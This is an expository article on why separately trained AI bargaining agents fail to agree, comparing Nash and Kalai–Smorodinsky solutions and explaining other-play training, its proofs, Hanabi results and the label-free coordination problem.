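# Other-play and symmetry-aware training as a remedy for rival bargaining conventions

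## Why separately trained bargainers fail to agree

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle on which agreement to make, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. Machine learning researchers have taken up the subject more recently than economists, because companies may train artificial agents to negotiate for them, and those agents will meet counterparts trained by others. Two agents that each divide a surplus smoothly with partners from their own training can still fail to agree with each other and get nothing.

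One proposed remedy is other-play, a training method that keeps an agent from relying on arbitrary names for actions and situations. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for games in which all players want the same thing. The method removes one cause of failed coordination, but bargainers can fail for other reasons, and telling these apart requires some terms from game theory.

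### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". A bargaining problem has several efficient agreements, meaning ones that nobody can improve for one side without hurting the other. Both sides prefer any of these to no agreement, but they rank them differently, which makes it hard to settle on one. The prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation, is easier in this respect because mutual cooperation is the one outcome worth aiming for, and the only obstacle is the temptation to defect. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, criticize work on learning agents for mostly using games of that easier sort.

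The disagreement point, written d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of payoffs that the two sides receive if they reach no agreement. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife, and each keeps what he has if they do not trade. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement requires both parties, while either one alone can cause disagreement.

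In the example used throughout, the capped token problem, two players can divide 120 tokens. Player 2 values every token equally. Player 1 values the first 60 equally and gains nothing from any beyond that. The tokens could be hours on a shared machine, where player 1 has a job that takes 60 hours. If the players do not agree, both get zero. An efficient agreement gives player 1 some number x between 0 and 60 and gives player 2 the other 120 − x. Player 1 wants x to be high and player 2 wants it to be low, but both prefer any x strictly between 0 and 60 to no deal.

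### Four solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem. Economists read such a rule either as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. Someone building a negotiating agent can use it in the second way, as a training target. The two players' payoffs from an agreement are u₁ and u₂.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). In the token problem this product is x(120 − x), which is largest at x = 60, so the Nash solution is (60, 60).

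Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that looks at what each player could hope for. Let a₁ be the most player 1 can get from any agreement that leaves player 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define a₂ the same way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which both players get the same fraction of their best possible gain:

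(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

With tokens, a₁ is 60 and a₂ is 120. Two thirds of each gives (40, 80), which uses up all 120 tokens.

The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains, u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂, as large as possible, which in practice means equal gains. In the token problem, this is again (60, 60). The utilitarian solution maximises the sum u₁ + u₂, which does not single out one efficient split here because they all add up to 120.

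Economists usually compare these rules by their axioms, the general properties that each one satisfies. Five matter here.

- *Efficiency*: the rule never picks an agreement that leaves a free improvement on the table.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same after the players trade places, they get equal payoffs.
- *Invariance to utility scale*: multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement. The numbers stand for preferences and nothing more.
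- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some agreements become unavailable and the one the rule picked is still there, the rule still picks it.
- *Monotonicity*: when more becomes possible, nobody loses. The strong form applies to every expansion of the set of possible payoffs. The individual form protects a player only when the expansion leaves the other player's best possible payoff where it was.

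| Solution | Efficient | Symmetric | Scale-invariant | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonic | Capped token problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | (60, 60) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | no | individual form only | (40, 80) |
| Egalitarian | weakly | yes | no | yes | strong form | (60, 60) |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | yes | no | any efficient split |

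The egalitarian rule is only weakly efficient. If player 1's cap in the token problem were 50 instead of 60, equal gains would stop at (50, 50), although player 2 could take another 20 tokens without making player 1 worse off. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by restricting the rule to efficient outcomes. They also call the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution monotonic without qualification, which is too strong, as Kıbrıs makes clear. If the cap is removed so that player 1 can enjoy all 120 tokens, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split moves from (40, 80) to (60, 60), and player 2 loses 20 tokens even though more outcomes have become possible.

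The Nash solution does worse on this count. If the efficient payoffs run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), the Nash solution is (75, 75). If the set then expands so that they run in a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), player 2 can get at least as much as before for every payoff to player 1, and each player's best possible payoff is still 100. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so player 2 loses 5.

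Scale invariance also has practical consequences. If we count player 1's payoff in half-tokens, 60 tokens are worth 120 to player 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still divide the tokens as before, but the egalitarian rule switches from 60–60 to 40–80, because 40 tokens now give player 1 a payoff of 80, equal to player 2's. A designer who writes "make the payoffs equal" into a training objective is therefore also deciding how to compare the two players' units.

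### Where Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky part

The two rules share the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Each proof of uniqueness needs one more axiom, and both proofs are easy to work through using the token problem.

Nash's solution is (60, 60). Without the cap, both players value all 120 tokens and the problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry together select (60, 60). The cap removes every agreement in which player 1's payoff exceeds 60, but (60, 60) is still available, so it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

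The other proof uses a smaller problem contained in the real one. Scale invariance allows player 1's payoffs to be doubled, which makes both players' best payoffs 120 and gives the 40–80 split payoffs of (80, 80). The smaller problem has corners (0, 0), (120, 0), (80, 80) and (0, 120). It is symmetric, so by efficiency and symmetry its solution is (80, 80). The real problem contains this smaller one and has the same best payoffs, so by individual monotonicity each player must get at least 80. No feasible agreement gives either player more than that without giving the other less, so the solution is the 40–80 split.

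The two sides disagree about one axiom, and reasonable people differ on whether player 1's cap should count against player 1. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would call a bargain fair when everything was available should be willing to rule out some of the bargains they were not going to make anyway, though he later had misgivings. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, records the main objection, which goes back to Luce and Raiffa in 1957. When the set of possible agreements shrinks at only one player's expense, it seems natural to adjust the outcome in the other's favour. The cap shrinks the set in this way, since it removes only agreements that gave player 1 more than half. Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution will add that at 60–60 player 1 gets everything they could want, while player 2 gets half of what they could want. The reply is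 that player 1 can use all 60 tokens as well as anybody, and that having no use for more is a poor reason to be left with 40.

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people. The pairs' behaviour was consistent with symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it consistently violated scale invariance, perhaps because they compared their payoffs with each other whenever they could. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy scale invariance, so the result supports neither and, if anything, favours the egalitarian rule.

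Letting agents adapt to each other for a long time may not settle on a single rule either, because the outcome depends on how they deviate from their best responses. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues) studies large populations whose members usually play a best response but occasionally deviate. If every deviation is equally likely, the population ends up near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If deviators only ever ask for more than their best response, it ends up near the Nash solution. If they also avoid costly deviations, the result is egalitarian. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) asks which division of a dollar a society can uphold at the lowest cost when people can grab more than their share, and the answer again depends on the assumptions. If the risk of detection is the same for any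 size of grab, the answer is the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Other assumptions about enforcement lead to the Nash solution or to an equal split of the money. Two designers who follow this literature closely could therefore choose different rules.

### What happens when the two conventions meet

A bargaining solution specifies the outcome players should reach, but working out what happens when two agents follow different solutions requires a game with rules. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived his solution a second time, from a model of the negotiation itself. The Nash demand game grew out of that line of work. In it, two players simultaneously demand shares of a total. If the demands fit within the total, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff.

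In this plain form the game has many equilibria, pairs of demands from which neither player gains by moving alone. For any x between 0 and 60, it is an equilibrium for player 1 to demand x and player 2 to demand 120 − x. A player who asked for more would wreck the deal, and one who asked for less would give tokens away. The rules alone do not select one of these splits. Nash singled out one equilibrium by changing the rules so that incompatible demands had some chance of going through. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

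The players need a convention, a way of playing that works only if both follow it. Herrmann and Skyrms give the example of a dropped phone call. If both people ring back, both get a busy line, and if both wait, nothing happens. The convention that emerged was for the original caller to ring back, but having the other person do it would have worked equally well.

Now suppose one designer trains an agent to play by the Nash solution, another trains one to play by Kalai–Smorodinsky, and each agent can take either role. The table gives the payoffs to player 1 and player 2, in that order.

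| | Player 2 demands 60 (Nash) | Player 2 demands 80 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 60 (Nash)** | 60, 60 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 40 (Kalai–Smorodinsky)** | 40, 60 | 40, 80 |

Self-play means training or testing an agent with partners from the same training run. Cross-play means testing it with a partner from a different run. Both agents look perfect in self-play because they and their partners claim all 120 tokens. The Nash agents demand 60 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky agents demand 40 as player 1 and 80 as player 2. In cross-play, when the Nash agent is player 1, the demands are 60 and 80, which exceed the 120 tokens available, so both agents get nothing. With the roles reversed, they demand 40 and 60, leaving 20 tokens unclaimed. The two agents' combined payoff therefore averages 50 tokens in cross-play, compared with 120 in self-play.

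Both players lose in cross-play, where player 1 averages 20 tokens and player 2 averages 30. Each would double its average, to 40 and 60 respectively, by always accepting the convention that suits it less, whatever the other did. But if both give way, they land in the lower left cell and waste 20 tokens every time.

These figures depend on the rules of the demand game, which allow a deal when demands are modest, even if they don't match. In the contract games that Hwang and colleagues use, players get nothing unless they name the same agreement, so the cross-play total would be 0 in both seatings. The figures do not depend on the sharp corner that the cap creates. Kıbrıs describes a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a more risk-averse candidate country that wants a high tariff. The Nash solution sets the tariff at one third and Kalai–Smorodinsky at about 0.38. The difference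 is small, but if the Union holds out for one third and the candidate for 0.38, they get no deal in the demand game.

Both agents in the token problem know the total, the cap and each other's payoffs, as Nash's idealised bargainers do, so their failure to agree does not come from ignorance of the game. Real negotiators often have to guess at these things, which gives them more ways to fail.

### Three sources of mismatch

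Separately trained agents can develop clashing conventions in at least three ways, and a cross-play score alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

Separately trained bargainers may fail to agree because they use different labels for the same behaviour. Suppose that after agreeing on a split, two players must both sign the same contract form, choosing between identically worded forms A and B. Agents from one training run always sign A, and agents from another always sign B. Both runs have learned to divide the tokens 60–60, but when their agents meet, they sign different forms and get nothing. Swapping the names of the forms would turn one policy into the other. Hu and colleagues trace many failures in cooperative games to this kind of mismatch, and give the choice between driving on the left and on the right as an everyday example. Agents that train together can settle such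 a choice arbitrarily, but agents that train apart have no way to ensure that they settle it the same way.

The agents may also have reached different equilibria with the same algorithm. Suppose one run of self-play on the token problem settles on demands of 47 and 73, and another on 31 and 89. If player 1 from the first run is paired with player 2 from the second, their demands add up to 136 instead of 120. Renaming the players can't turn one outcome into the other, because player 1 gets 16 fewer tokens in the second. Each split resulted from the run's random starting point and chance events during learning, not from anyone's choice. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues found that runs of a well-known learning algorithm on a small bargaining game settled on different efficient outcomes, and that agents from different runs often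 clashed when paired.

The designers may instead have chosen different principles of fairness, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. This is why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agents fail to agree. Their earlier draft uses an example from Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. A buyer's agent has authority to pay at most 16,000 dollars for a house, while the seller is bound to a price of 19,000, so the sale fails although both might have preferred a compromise. A trained policy is similarly committed, before bargaining begins, to one way of trading off its designer's interests against the other side's.

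Bargainers can make the same incompatible demands whether their training runs reached different equilibria by accident or their designers chose different principles. Player 2 might demand 80 because its designer believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or because its training run happened to stop there. When runs of one algorithm settle on different splits, a more reliable algorithm or an objective that singles out one split makes them agree. But when the designers disagree, more reliable training makes the problem worse, because perfectly trained Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agents clash every time they meet.

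This is why Stastny and colleagues separate cross-play between agents that trained towards the same idea of a good outcome from cross-play between agents that trained towards different ones. The game also matters. In a symmetric bargaining problem, every impartial principle recommends the same outcome, if the players can use a shared coin toss where they need one. Without the cap, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian designers all arrive at 60–60. They could train and test on such games without finding out that they disagree.

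Different bargaining rules may give the same solution even in an asymmetric game. Stastny and colleagues use a game in which the players must choose the same one of two options, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the players can use coin tosses to choose between the options, the Nash solution is (3, 1.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same, because it gives each player an equal fraction of their best possible payoff, here three quarters of 4 and of 2. The egalitarian solution is (2, 2). In the token problem, the Nash and egalitarian solutions coincide instead, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differs.

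Of these three sources of mismatch, symmetry-aware training is most likely to remove different labels, since other-play was designed for them. Whether it can remove accidental equilibria and opposed principles depends on what counts as a symmetry of a bargaining game. It also complicates matters that Hu and colleagues designed other-play for games in which both agents receive the same reward, which is not the case when two players divide 120 tokens.

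## How other-play trains an agent

Other-play is self-play, except that the names the partner uses are randomly changed. An agent that depends on both sides calling the same contract "form A" then loses reward during training and learns not to rely on the name.

Hu and colleagues had in mind designers who work separately, such as car makers whose self-driving vehicles have to deal with each other on the road. These designers can agree on how to train their agents, but not on what the agents will do. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) allows the designers to agree beforehand on a learning rule, as long as it doesn't refer to any particular game. That excludes "always sign form A", which is a policy for one game, but permits "train with other-play".

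### Cooperative games and their symmetries

Other-play applies to games in which all agents receive the same reward and each may see only part of the game's state. Such a game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the game is in some state s, and each agent gets an observation o and chooses an action. The combined actions a determine the reward R and the probability of each next state s′. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action after any history τ of its own observations and actions. J(π₁, π₂) is the expected return, or expected total reward, when agent 1 follows policy π₁ and agent 2 follows π₂.

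A symmetry φ renames the states, observations and actions but leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues require three things of it:

- The game moves between states with the same probabilities: P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a).
- The rewards are the same: R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′).
- The agents make the same observations under their new names: O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a).

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add that each starting state must be as likely as before. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with its goal in the exact middle. Mirroring the grid from left to right changes nothing, as long as the commands "left" and "right" are also swapped.

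Applying a symmetry φ to a policy π gives a relabeled policy φ(π), which chooses action φ(a) after history φ(τ) as often as π chooses a after τ. For example, if φ swaps two identical contract forms, A and B, it turns the policy "always sign A" into "always sign B".

Hu and colleagues' definition covers only games in which all agents have the same actions and observations, and it does not allow agents to swap places. Treutlein and colleagues removed both restrictions. Bargaining requires the wider definition because a buyer and a seller may have different moves.

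### The two objectives and the lever game

Let Φ be the set of all the game's symmetries, including the trivial one that renames nothing. The two training objectives are:

Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂).

Other-play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ, each equally likely.

A game with ten levers shows the difference. Two agents each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, the reward is 1.0 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry because it leaves the game unchanged, but the tenth can't be swapped with any other lever.

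Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1.0. Two separate runs settle on the same one only one time in nine, so their average score in cross-play is about 0.11.

For other-play, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 pull one of the nine better levers. After a random reshuffle, agent 2's choice among the nine is equally likely to be any of them, whatever it was before. The other-play score is therefore

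q₁q₂/9 + 0.9(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

This is linear in each probability, so its maximum is at an extreme. The agents score 1/9 if both always pull one of the nine levers, and 0.9 if both always pull the tenth. Other-play therefore selects the tenth lever, the only one that a successful self-play run never chooses. Hu and colleagues ran both methods with 30 random seeds and got the expected results.

| Training | With its own partner | With a partner from another run |
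|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | about 0.11 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-play helps only when agents have something distinctive to agree on. If all ten levers give a reward of 1.0, every policy has an other-play score of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from this limitation and gives agents each other's attention as a further cue. Two bargainers who must sign the same one of two identical forms face the same limitation, because they will match half the time whatever they do. If there is also a form C, with different wording and a filing fee, other-play agents will sign C as long as the fee is less than half of the surplus.

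The meaning of a signal can be as arbitrary as the choice of a lever. In a game that Hayler and colleagues use, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The reward is 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off, which doesn't change the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the reward by 5. "Light on means cat" earns 10 with a partner who reads it that way and −10 with one who reads it the other way, so its other-play score is 0. Removing the wall scores 5. Hayler and colleagues had language models play this game without special training. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, both models treated their own interpretation as the usual one.

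### Why the score predicts play between strangers

During training, the other-play objective relabels only one of the two agents. Hu and colleagues prove that it still equals the score of two agents relabeled independently, which is in effect what happens to agents trained separately.

First, giving both agents the same relabeling doesn't change their expected return, so J(π₁, π₂) = J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)). Similarly, if a whole country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, the new convention causes no extra crashes. Second, applying one fixed relabeling after each relabeling in Φ produces every member of Φ exactly once, though possibly in a different order.

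The proof then takes three steps.

1. Start with the other-play score, the average of J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) over all φ₂.
2. Apply another relabeling φ₁ to both agents. By the first fact, J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) has the same value. This is true for every φ₁, so averaging over φ₁ as well makes no difference.
3. Hold φ₁ fixed and let φ₂ run through Φ. By the second fact, the combination of φ₁ and φ₂ also runs through Φ once, so a plain φ₂ can replace it. The result is the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) over independent φ₁ and φ₂.

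In that last expression, each agent draws its own relabeling at random before the game and keeps it until the end. Each agent therefore plays the uniform mixture of π over its relabelings, written π_Φ, so the other-play score of π equals J(π_Φ). In the lever game, for example, the mixture of "always pull lever 3" pulls each of the nine better levers with probability 1/9, so two players who use it independently match with probability 9 × 1/81, or 1/9.

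Hu and colleagues use this result to argue that designers should choose other-play. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each designer such that neither could do better by switching rules alone, and they claim that the best such equilibrium is for both to use other-play. They argue that without shared names, no learning rule can favour one relabeled version of a policy over another. The partner therefore in effect faces a uniform mixture of the policy's relabeled versions, and other-play finds the policy whose mixture scores highest. In the lever game, an agent trained with other-play always pulls the 0.9 lever, so its partner earns nothing by pulling any other lever.

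Treutlein and colleagues note that this argument assumes a unique best policy. The proof gives the score only when both agents come from the same joint policy, up to relabeling. If two policies that are not relabelings of each other tie for the highest score, one designer may end up with the first and the other with the second, and the proof does not show that these work together. Such ties occur even in a game with two levers and two rounds.

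### Training step by step

In practice other-play needs no new learning algorithm, only a layer of translation between each agent and the game.

1. Write down the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each training episode, draw a symmetry at random for each agent, independently of the other agent's.
3. Throughout the episode, translate each observation into the agent's current names before passing it on, and translate the agent's action back before the game carries it out.
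4. Give both agents the shared reward and update their policies with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. After training, remove the translation and let the agent play.

Symmetries leave the game unchanged, so the translation only replaces each agent's policy with a relabeled one. The proof shows that relabeling both agents, as in step 2, gives the same score as relabeling one.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours that the rules treat alike, so the colours can be reordered in 120 ways. Suppose that in one episode agent 1 sees red cards as blue and agent 2 sees them as green. If agent 1 gives a hint about its partner's "blue" cards, agent 2 learns which of its cards are "green". A code in which "blue" means "discard your first card" fails because the partner receives a different colour from one episode to the next. The partner still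 learns that the hinted cards share a colour.

Training on this objective can get stuck. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, if the partner always pulls one of the nine better levers, switching to the tenth earns nothing, so two agents can stay at a score of 1/9. The tenth lever becomes the better choice only when the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time, and an agent that starts by pulling all ten equally often falls just short of that. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the points where learning comes to rest, with each agent playing a best response to its randomly relabeled partner, as the solutions of other-play. Their agents reached 0.9, but in a new game it is sensible to train several times and compare the other-play scores.

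### The first tests in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play cards in rising order in each of the five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Hints are limited, so players benefit from giving them extra meanings, and agents that train together invent codes that other agents can't read.

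Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They tested SAD with and without other-play, and each version with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, can be discarded or is unknown. They trained twelve models for each of the four combinations, using four network designs and three random seeds, and then paired the models with each other. The table shows average scores in two-player games.

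| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetries, raised cross-play slightly more on its own. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the score by another 4.4 points, or 1.4 when the worst model is excluded from both groups. The combination was still the best and most consistent of the four setups.

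Other-play by itself left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores, partly because agents could still form private codes that treat all colours alike. Reshuffling the colours during training does nothing to discourage such codes. For example, the worst partner of the best SAD + other-play model used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play bot, which had also trained on the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play bot, in random order and without knowing anything about either. To reduce the influence of luck, two different people played each deck, one with each bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games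 with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004). The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high score of that kind was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

This was a small test with a weak opponent. Siu, Peña and colleagues object in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that it measured only scores, gave each person a single game with each bot and did not account for experience. They had 29 people play three games with the other-play bot and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. Other-play also no longer holds the cross-play record in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues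 (2025) reached a cross-play score of 24.45 without it in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, by rewarding agents for acting more randomly during training.

### What the user must supply

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts, which Forkel and colleagues call its big drawback. The list is obvious in Hanabi but may not be in a large game. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the symmetries is in general as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoid the full search by training several self-play policies and looking for relabelings that turn one into another.

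The list can treat too many levers as interchangeable or too few, and either mistake can make agents fail to coordinate. If it wrongly includes all ten, every policy scores about 0.1 and training doesn't favor the tenth. If it leaves out one of the nine better levers, that lever is treated as unique and other-play selects it, with a training score of 1.0. An agent trained by another designer whose list leaves out a different lever will also score 1.0 in training, but the two agents will never match.

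The method also needs a shared reward, since J is a single number that both agents maximize. A designer can add up separate rewards, as *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) does when it uses the other-play objective to simulate how opinions spread. In the capped token problem, though, training on the sum would teach two bargainers not to waste tokens but give them no reason to prefer 60–60 to 40–80, since both total 120.

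Finally, the partner has to use other-play too. In the lever game, an other-play agent paired with a self-play agent always pulls a different lever and earns nothing, while two self-play agents average 0.11. The loss is smaller in Hanabi. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) reports that an other-play agent averaged 23.9 points with a copy of itself, 23.0 with other agents trained by the same method and 16.4 with agents of other kinds, including a bot that makes random moves. No other agent it covered did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner.

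Agents trained with other-play can work together about as well when their training code differs in some details as when it is identical. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with 22 variants of one program that differed in details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped the eleven variants that played poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, against 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same variant, a difference well within the margin of error. All 22 variants came from one team and used the same basic learning algorithm, so this is a milder test than pairing agents from two companies that each wrote their own program from a published description.

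## Label-free coordination and the ties that remain

The argument for other-play fails when policies that are not relabelings of each other tie for the highest score. Showing when this happens requires a precise account of what separate designers share, which Hu and colleagues had left to intuition. Treutlein and colleagues provided one and called the result the label-free coordination problem. They proved that other-play does not always solve this problem and added a rule that does, but concluded that label-free coordination was the wrong problem to solve.

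### One game under many names

An isomorphism between two games pairs up their agents, states, actions and observations so that corresponding situations have the same rewards and probabilities. Both games must also last equally long. In the lever game, for example, one designer may call the 0.9 lever "lever 10" and another may call it "lever 1". Their reward tables differ, but an isomorphism that maps lever 10 to lever 1 shows that the games are the same.

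An automorphism is an isomorphism from a game to itself, which is the kind of symmetry that other-play uses.

Isomorphic games can look different. Suppose two agents get 1 for pulling levers with the same number and −1 otherwise. If we swap the numbers on agent 2's two levers, the agents get 1 for pulling levers with different numbers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) makes the same point about Schelling's heads-or-tails game, in which two people win if they name the same side of a coin. For players who ignore labels, this is equivalent to a game won by naming different sides. The only neutral way to play is to choose each option equally often. With n options, this produces a match with probability 1/n, whatever the partner does.

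In the label-free coordination game, the players are designers who each choose a learning algorithm. For a game D with two agents, it works as follows.

1. Each designer receives a copy of D with randomly renumbered agents, states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer trains a joint policy on that copy, with one part for each agent.
3. A randomly chosen isomorphism translates each joint policy back into the terms of D.
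4. Agent 1 follows its part of the first designer's policy, agent 2 follows its part of the second designer's policy, and both designers receive the expected return.

If the designers use algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, their payoff U(σ₁, σ₂) is the average return over all these random draws. The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm σ to recommend to everybody so that U(σ, σ) is as large as possible.

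Every designer gets a copy of the same game with the same reward, and only the labels differ. The setup therefore can't represent a designer who prefers a 40–80 token split to a 60–60 one.

Symmetries affect step 3. If D has symmetries, several isomorphisms translate a given copy back into D, and any two of them differ by exactly one symmetry. Picking one at random therefore has the same effect as other-play's random relabeling, so each agent again plays the uniform mixture of its policy's relabeled versions. Treutlein and colleagues call two policies equivalent if they have the same mixture, and it doesn't matter which of two equivalent policies a designer finds.

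Unlike the original, their version of other-play includes player swaps, the symmetries that exchange the agents, which make training harder. Suppose two interchangeable agents each choose A or B. They get 1 if they choose differently, −1/2 if both choose A and −1 if both choose B. In self-play, one agent learns A, the other learns B, and they score 1. With player swaps, either agent can end up in either position, so both in effect follow the same rule. The best rule is to choose A with probability 4/7, which scores 1/7, while no deterministic policy scores more than 1/8.

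Without player swaps, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, so designers can use any standard learning algorithm. With player swaps, the algorithm must be able to learn specific probabilities. Treutlein and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, because they did not see how to apply methods that learn the value of each action.

### Two levers and two rounds

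The simplest game in which other-play leaves a tie has two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

At first nothing distinguishes the levers, so the agents pull each one half the time and match half the time. After a match, they can both repeat the lever they just pulled or both switch to the other one, and either plan earns 1 in the second round. Relabeling does not disrupt these plans, because each agent keeps the same relabeling for the whole episode and "the lever we both just pulled" refers to the same lever under any names.

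After a mismatch, one agent should switch and the other should stay, but nothing determines which. Both agents must therefore repeat their lever with the same probability p. They match if exactly one of them repeats, so their expected reward is

2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)².

The agents can score at most 0, by choosing at random. The published proof gives 0 for every p, but this error doesn't affect the result. Over both rounds, "repeat" and "switch" each score ½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½. If one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, they always lose the second round after winning the first, and the total is ½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

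| | Agent 2 repeats after a match | Agent 2 switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 repeats after a match** | ½ | −½ |
| **Agent 1 switches after a match** | −½ | ½ |

Other-play favors neither plan, so chance determines which one a training run finds. If a fraction α of runs find "repeat" and the rest find "switch", agents from separate runs score ½ − 2α(1 − α) on average. With an even split this is 0, the same as if the agents pulled levers at random in both rounds.

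Starting their programs from the same random seed would not help the designers. Their copies of the game have different numbering, which changes the data the algorithm learns from and probably has much the same effect as a new seed.

Whether a tie occurs depends on details of the game. With ten equal levers instead of two, "switch" no longer works after a match because there are nine levers to switch to, so "repeat" is the only best plan. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties rather than poor optimisation may explain why agents trained with plain other-play scored eight points less in Hanabi with partners from other training runs than with partners from their own. They did not test this. Exact ties may be rare in a game this large, but policies with nearly equal scores could cause the same problem.

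### Breaking ties with a shared rule

Treutlein and colleagues propose a tie-breaking function, a rule shared by the designers in advance that ranks the policies with the highest other-play score. It must pick one winner in each game, counting equivalent policies as one, and the winner must not depend on how a designer's copy of the game is numbered. In the two-round game, a rule could favour the policy whose actions change least between rounds, which is "repeat". Another could favour whichever policy training finds most often.

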